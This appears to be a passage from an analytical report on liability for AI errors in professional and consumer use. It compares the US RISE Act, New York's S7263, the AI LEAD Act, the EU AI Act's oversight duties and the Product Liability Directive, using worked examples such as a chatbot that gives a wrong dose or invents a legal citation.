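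### The case for the bill

Supporters of the bill think professionals can judge a tool if they know its limits. The bill's findings say that developers of many AI systems disclose too little for professionals to assess when to use them. Lummis's office says professionals would keep their legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice. That duty comes from existing malpractice law, not from the bill.

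The disclosures could be useful even if few doctors read them. A hospital could compare the error rates of two dosing tools before buying one, and researchers could test the published claims. The documentation would also make some malpractice cases clearer. If it warned that a tool was unreliable for children, a doctor who used the tool for a child without checking the dose would have a weak defence.

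The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed it. VentureBeat reports that the project's policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, had three reservations: a company could keep its specification secret by giving up the immunity, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. Any bill that offers immunity in exchange for disclosure has the first problem, and the companies with the most to hide might well refuse to disclose.

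The learned intermediary rule is a partial precedent. It lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, but the patient can still sue over a badly manufactured drug and, in many states, over a badly designed one. The RISE Act would also protect a developer from those kinds of claims, so the precedent supports a much smaller immunity than the bill offers.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

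A doctor might learn from a model card that one dose in 500 is wrong, but not which one. She can check a dose against the standard range, much as a lawyer can look up a case. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch, as the experiments with planted errors showed. The bill gives the developer the same immunity for both kinds of error.

The client also loses a defendant who can pay. Suppose a patient's losses come to $3 million, and a jury would put 60% of the fault on the doctor and 40% on the developer. The doctor has $1 million of insurance and no other assets. Today, if each defendant owes only its own share, the patient collects $1 million from the doctor's insurer and $1.2 million from the developer. Under the RISE Act, she would collect only the insurer's $1 million. States differ on whether a jury can still assign a share of fault to an immune party, and the bill doesn't address this, but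 she would get the same amount either way because the doctor has no more money. Clients of lawyers could do worse, because most states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

Immunity would give developers less reason to fix faults. Suppose a repair costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of injuries, $2.5 million of them to professionals' patients. A developer liable for all of these injuries should make the repair. If it were immune from claims by the professionals' patients, it would face claims for only $500,000, so it would save money by describing the fault in its documentation instead. Hospitals might then buy a competitor's product, and a developer that ignored a deadly fault for long enough could lose its immunity for recklessness. Both risks would give it some reason to make the repair, but less directly than liability would.

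The 30-day clause also gives a developer a reason not to look for faults, because the 30 days start only when it discovers one. The requirement to match its peers' model cards would help if those peers tested their systems thoroughly.

### Yao's duty to cross-examine

A narrower approach would protect the developer only when the professional had a fair chance to catch the mistake. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares a professional who follows AI advice to one who relies on a consultant, such as a lawyer using a forensic accountant's analysis. The lawyer has a duty to "cross-examine" the advice by thinking independently, rejecting what is obviously wrong and asking about anything unclear. If she follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without checking it, she bears at least part of the loss.

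Responsibility moves back to the consultant if he hid important information or presented a guess as a fact. Yao would apply this to AI developers through the law of negligent misrepresentation. The system should show how uncertain its answers are, give its sources, and flag unusual questions that its training may not cover.

Yao illustrates the rule with two versions of *Mata v. Avianca*. In one, the system presents invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, without giving sources or a reminder to verify them, and the developer may be liable. In the other, it labels the cases as unverified and includes an instruction to check a legal database. A lawyer who ignores this bears most of the responsibility.

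Yao's proposal improves on the RISE Act mainly by making liability depend on what the professional saw with that particular answer. In the blood thinner example, a developer could not rely on a public model card if the dose appeared on the doctor's screen with no source and no sign of doubt. Yao would also require developers to keep records of what the system displayed and let a court hold missing records against them. Without such records, the patient would have little chance of proving what his doctor saw.

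But a developer could meet this test too easily by labelling every answer "unverified", which would give the doctor no more information than a general disclaimer. The information also has to help her spot errors, which CORA's citations and the stated confidence in Ahuja's tests often failed to do. A court applying Yao's rule should therefore ask for evidence that the warnings help professionals catch errors. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal on users, and that displays of uncertainty might overload them.

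### New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals

New York's S7263 focuses on lay users. The original version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a company from letting its chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime or unauthorised legal practice if an unlicensed person gave it. The covered professions included medicine, nursing, pharmacy and law. Anyone who suffered a loss could sue for damages, and telling users they were talking to a chatbot was no defence. Dechert (2026) notes that similar laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee cover fewer professions.

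Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and professional practice began. A cautious company might have blocked both.

The New York State Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, and much of the coverage describes the older version. The current text only bars operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional, and it excuses them if the user deliberately got around the safeguards. Developers that merely license their technology to an operator are still exempt.

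The amendment also removed the right to sue. The state attorney general could instead seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In March, the bill's sponsor had argued for a right to damages in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026). The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", but the patient at home would get no damages under the new section. If the chatbot gave him the wrong dose without claiming to be a doctor or pharmacist, the operator might not have broken the law.

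The narrower ban is easier to obey and blocks fewer useful answers. But a bad dose is equally risky whether or not the chatbot claims to have a medical licence. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and the matching Assembly bill reached its third-reading calendar on 1 June. The page lists no later action on either.

### Federal drafts that add liability

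Other members of Congress want to make developers liable more often. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car whose maker parents can sue. The bill would create federal claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties, according to the summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

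In the blood thinner example, the AI LEAD Act would almost reverse the result of the RISE Act. The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses an AI system for themselves or others, so it appears to cover the doctor. She would be liable if she had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would dismiss her from the case as long as the developer was solvent and within its jurisdiction. If the developer could not pay, she could be held liable in its place and then seek reimbursement.

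That protects patients from an insolvent developer, but it could also excuse a doctor who carelessly accepted a tenfold overdose. The patient could probably still bring an ordinary malpractice claim, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Congress should state explicitly that patients can still bring these claims, since otherwise doctors could lose one of their reasons to check AI output.

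Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, includes similar claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. That would matter to someone like the tenant, whose loss from a failed lawsuit would be purely financial.

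The newest proposals deal mainly with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

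Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House now also favours lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. The RISE Act would work against that policy because it would bar many of the lawsuits that could push a developer to fix a dangerous dosing error.

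## European Union rules on user competence and defective software

The RISE Act would protect developers because the user already holds a licence. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies less on users' existing skills. It requires organisations that use certain AI systems to put competent people in charge of them, and developers to build the systems so that those people can oversee them. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, determines when a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its developer.

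The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are part of products, including many medical devices, that already need outside safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for both groups. The table gives the new dates from the official text on EUR-Lex.

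| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers | Support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design for human oversight | Same dates as Article 13 |
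| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent people to oversee the system | Same dates as Article 13 |

These duties do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it, unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

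### Training fitted to the employee

Article 4 covers all AI systems, so it would apply to the letting agency's chatbot if the agency were in the EU. The agency would have to support its employees' "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It would have to consider their technical knowledge, experience, education and training, as well as the people affected by the system. It should therefore give more help to employees who know less. A solicitor on the staff might only need to hear that language models invent cases, while a clerk would also need to know where to look up a case and whom to ask about its meaning.

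Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the original Article 4 was stricter. Employers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

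The change is understandable, because no employer can guarantee what a clerk will remember. But the agency could now email its staff a short guide and argue that it had done enough. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, which could make such a token effort harder to defend.

### Instructions, design and oversight

Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk AI system that marks possible tumours on mammograms. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of patients. If the system misses more tumours in dense breast tissue, the hospital should be able to learn this from the instructions and arrange a second reading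 for patients with dense tissue.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors trained in AI still followed wrong advice in the trial described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk. The developer could reduce that risk directly, for example by hiding the system's marks until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion.

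Article 14 is more demanding for AI that identifies people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Suppose the system produces 100 wrong matches and each reviewer catches 60% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will miss 16 of the wrong matches, compared with 40 for a single reviewer. The real number would probably be higher because both reviewers have seen the system's answer and may be misled by the same resemblance.

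The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a trainee who spots an error can do little about it if she can't overrule the system. A consultant with 30 seconds for each scan has the competence and authority, but arguably not the support. The hospital must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the hospital has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous.

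A court applying *Wilsher* judges a doctor by the post she fills, but only after a patient has been harmed. Article 26 requires the hospital to fill the post with a competent person beforehand. But the article doesn't define competence, and a hospital could probably satisfy an inspector with a medical licence and a certificate from a training course. The test with planted errors suggested earlier would give better evidence of competence.

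The rules for medical AI could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product safety laws give equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. It can limit Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to supply competent people even if the developer's duties shrank.

### Users without duties

The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A tenant using a chatbot for her own lawsuit is therefore not a deployer and has none of these duties. The same is true of a doctor who asks a chatbot about her own rash, despite her expertise. If her receptionist uses the same chatbot to answer patients' questions, the medical practice is a deployer. The Act distinguishes professional from personal use, and whether use is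 professional is much easier to establish than a person's expertise.

The exemption doesn't excuse the tenant from other laws, so a court can still require her to check a citation, or can reduce her damages if she was careless. But no one has to train her, because Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf.

Lawyers' use of AI is also mostly exempt from the strictest duties. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not similar tools used in a law firm. A firm must support its lawyers' AI literacy under Article 4, while the duty to check each citation comes from professional and court rules.

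The AI Act also gives injured people no right to compensation. It relies on regulators, who can impose fines, so a patient who wants compensation from a developer has to claim it under another law.

### Liability for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The 27 member states must put the directive into effect in national law by 9 December 2026.

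The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it commercially, but free and open-source software from a non-commercial source is not. A hospital that puts its own name on an AI tool takes on a manufacturer's liability.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the expectations of the public at large, not those of the person who was hurt. A court must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, and the needs of the group it is intended for. The developer of a tool for cardiologists can assume that users know which drugs are dangerous together, whereas the developer of an app for patients can't. The intended users' expertise therefore affects what the developer has to build,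 but a cardiologist who uses the patients' app is entitled to the same safety as everyone else.

A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so listing every possible error would not protect the developer. Contract terms can't exclude or cap this liability either, so the $100 limit in Anthropic's terms would not apply to a claim under the directive.

Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult for a patient. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

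- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage

If the defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. In a technically complex case, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving her case only has to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the injury. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

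The second item in the list connects the directive to the AI Act. If a developer breaks a safety requirement in Article 13 or 14 of the Act, an injured patient could use the breach to establish a presumption that the product is defective. The 2026 amendments also postponed this option, so until the articles apply, the patient will have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

The AI Act's rules on records fit less well with the directive. A hospital must keep a high-risk system's logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the directive, a patient has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A missed tumour can go unnoticed for more than six months, so the hospital should keep its logs for years.

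### A patient injured by a health chatbot

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks a health chatbot what to do about his back pain. The chatbot's maker markets it to consumers and released it in the EU in 2027. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen without asking about his other medicines, although taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. He spends a week in hospital with a stomach bleed. His losses total €40,000, including €12,000 in lost wages.

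The directive covers personal injury and the financial losses that result from it, including his lost wages. His best argument that the chatbot was defective is that a health chatbot for the public should ask users about their other medicines before recommending a drug. He doesn't need to show that the public can expect perfect medical advice. He can ask for the company's test results, which may show whether it knew that the chatbot often skipped this question.

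The company could reply that the advice was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. It would cite *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). In that case, a newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

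The man can reasonably answer that the newspaper only carried the columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's software produced the recommendation and failed to ask a necessary question. In the preamble to the new directive, the European Parliament and Council say that software can cause damage "through its execution", which supports him. But the preamble excludes the content of digital files, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on a chatbot's answer, so his claim is arguable but not certain.

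The company could also point out that the leaflet in the ibuprofen box warned against taking it with blood thinners. A court may reduce or refuse his compensation if his own fault contributed to the injury. The directive leaves the size of the reduction to national law. Someone else's fault does not reduce what the developer owes him, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from that person.

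The next table assumes that a court has found the chatbot defective and that the injured person lost €40,000. The percentages are invented.

| Who followed the chatbot's advice | Who was careless | What the developer owes the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Patient treating himself | The patient, 25% at fault | €30,000 |
| Doctor treating herself | The doctor, 75% at fault | €10,000 |
| Doctor treating a patient | The doctor, 75% at fault | €40,000 |

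The doctor's training can count against her when she is the victim, because she should have recognised the danger, but it can't reduce her patient's claim against the developer. Under the RISE Act, the patient in the bottom row would probably have no claim against the developer.

### A litigant who cites an invented case

Now suppose the tenant is suing in Ireland for the return of a €2,000 deposit. A chatbot gives her an invented decision, she builds her argument on it, and she loses. The judge also orders her to pay €3,000 towards the landlord's costs.

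The tenant lost only money, so she has no claim under the directive for the €5,000, even if the developer admits its software was faulty. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss by itself. The man with the stomach bleed can recover lost wages because they followed from a physical injury.

Psychological harm counts as personal injury if it is medically recognised, so an illness brought on by the lost case might qualify, but ordinary distress would not. Even with a diagnosis, she would have to persuade a court that inventing a citation made the chatbot unsafe, rather than just bad at legal research.

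Her landlord couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of searching for the invented case either, since that loss is also financial. If the landlord is a company, it can't claim at all, because the directive treats only natural persons as injured persons. The same rule would exclude an insurer like Nippon.

The rules also limit claims for property and data used for work. If faulty software destroys a laptop that its owner uses both privately and for work, she can claim for the laptop but not for lost files that she used for work, even if she also used them privately. She also can't claim for a machine used only in her business.

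The tenant may still sue in contract or negligence under national law. EU consumer law could also entitle her to a price reduction if the chatbot she paid for did not perform as promised, but her subscription may have cost only €20. To recover the €5,000, she would probably have to prove that the developer was careless and owed her a duty to prevent financial loss, the same difficulty she would face in England.

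### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims over AI. Claimants would still have had to prove that a developer or user was at fault, but under certain conditions courts would have presumed that this fault caused what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

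The proposal would have been more lenient towards personal users, applying the presumption to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. A tenant asking a chatbot a question would normally have done neither.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that this would leave legal uncertainty and favour large technology companies. The Product Liability Directive does not cover, for example, a claim that a bank carelessly used AI to refuse someone a loan. An applicant who suffers discrimination or financial loss has to rely on other laws, and may struggle to prove what the AI system did.

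Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that a directive would still have left different rules in different countries. Her criticism of the legal form is fair, but it could equally support a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A better reason for waiting is that courts have not yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, so no one knows how many injured people it will fail to help.

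The withdrawal probably made little difference to the tenant. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided to act on it. It also left the question of which kinds of loss deserve compensation to national law. The person who was refused a loan had more to lose from the withdrawal.

### When the new product rules apply

Some countries may miss the deadline. By June 2026, about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. A draft gives an injured person no new rights until the national parliament passes it.

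If the man with the stomach bleed lives in a country that has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, he can't rely on the directive alone against the chatbot company. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and he might be able to sue the state for the delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

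Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that, after a correction to the text, the new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But a substantial modification can make it a new product, even if the company delivers the change as an update. If the company installs a new model that starts recommending drugs, and did not foresee this in its original risk assessment, a patient injured by the new advice could argue that the new directive applies.
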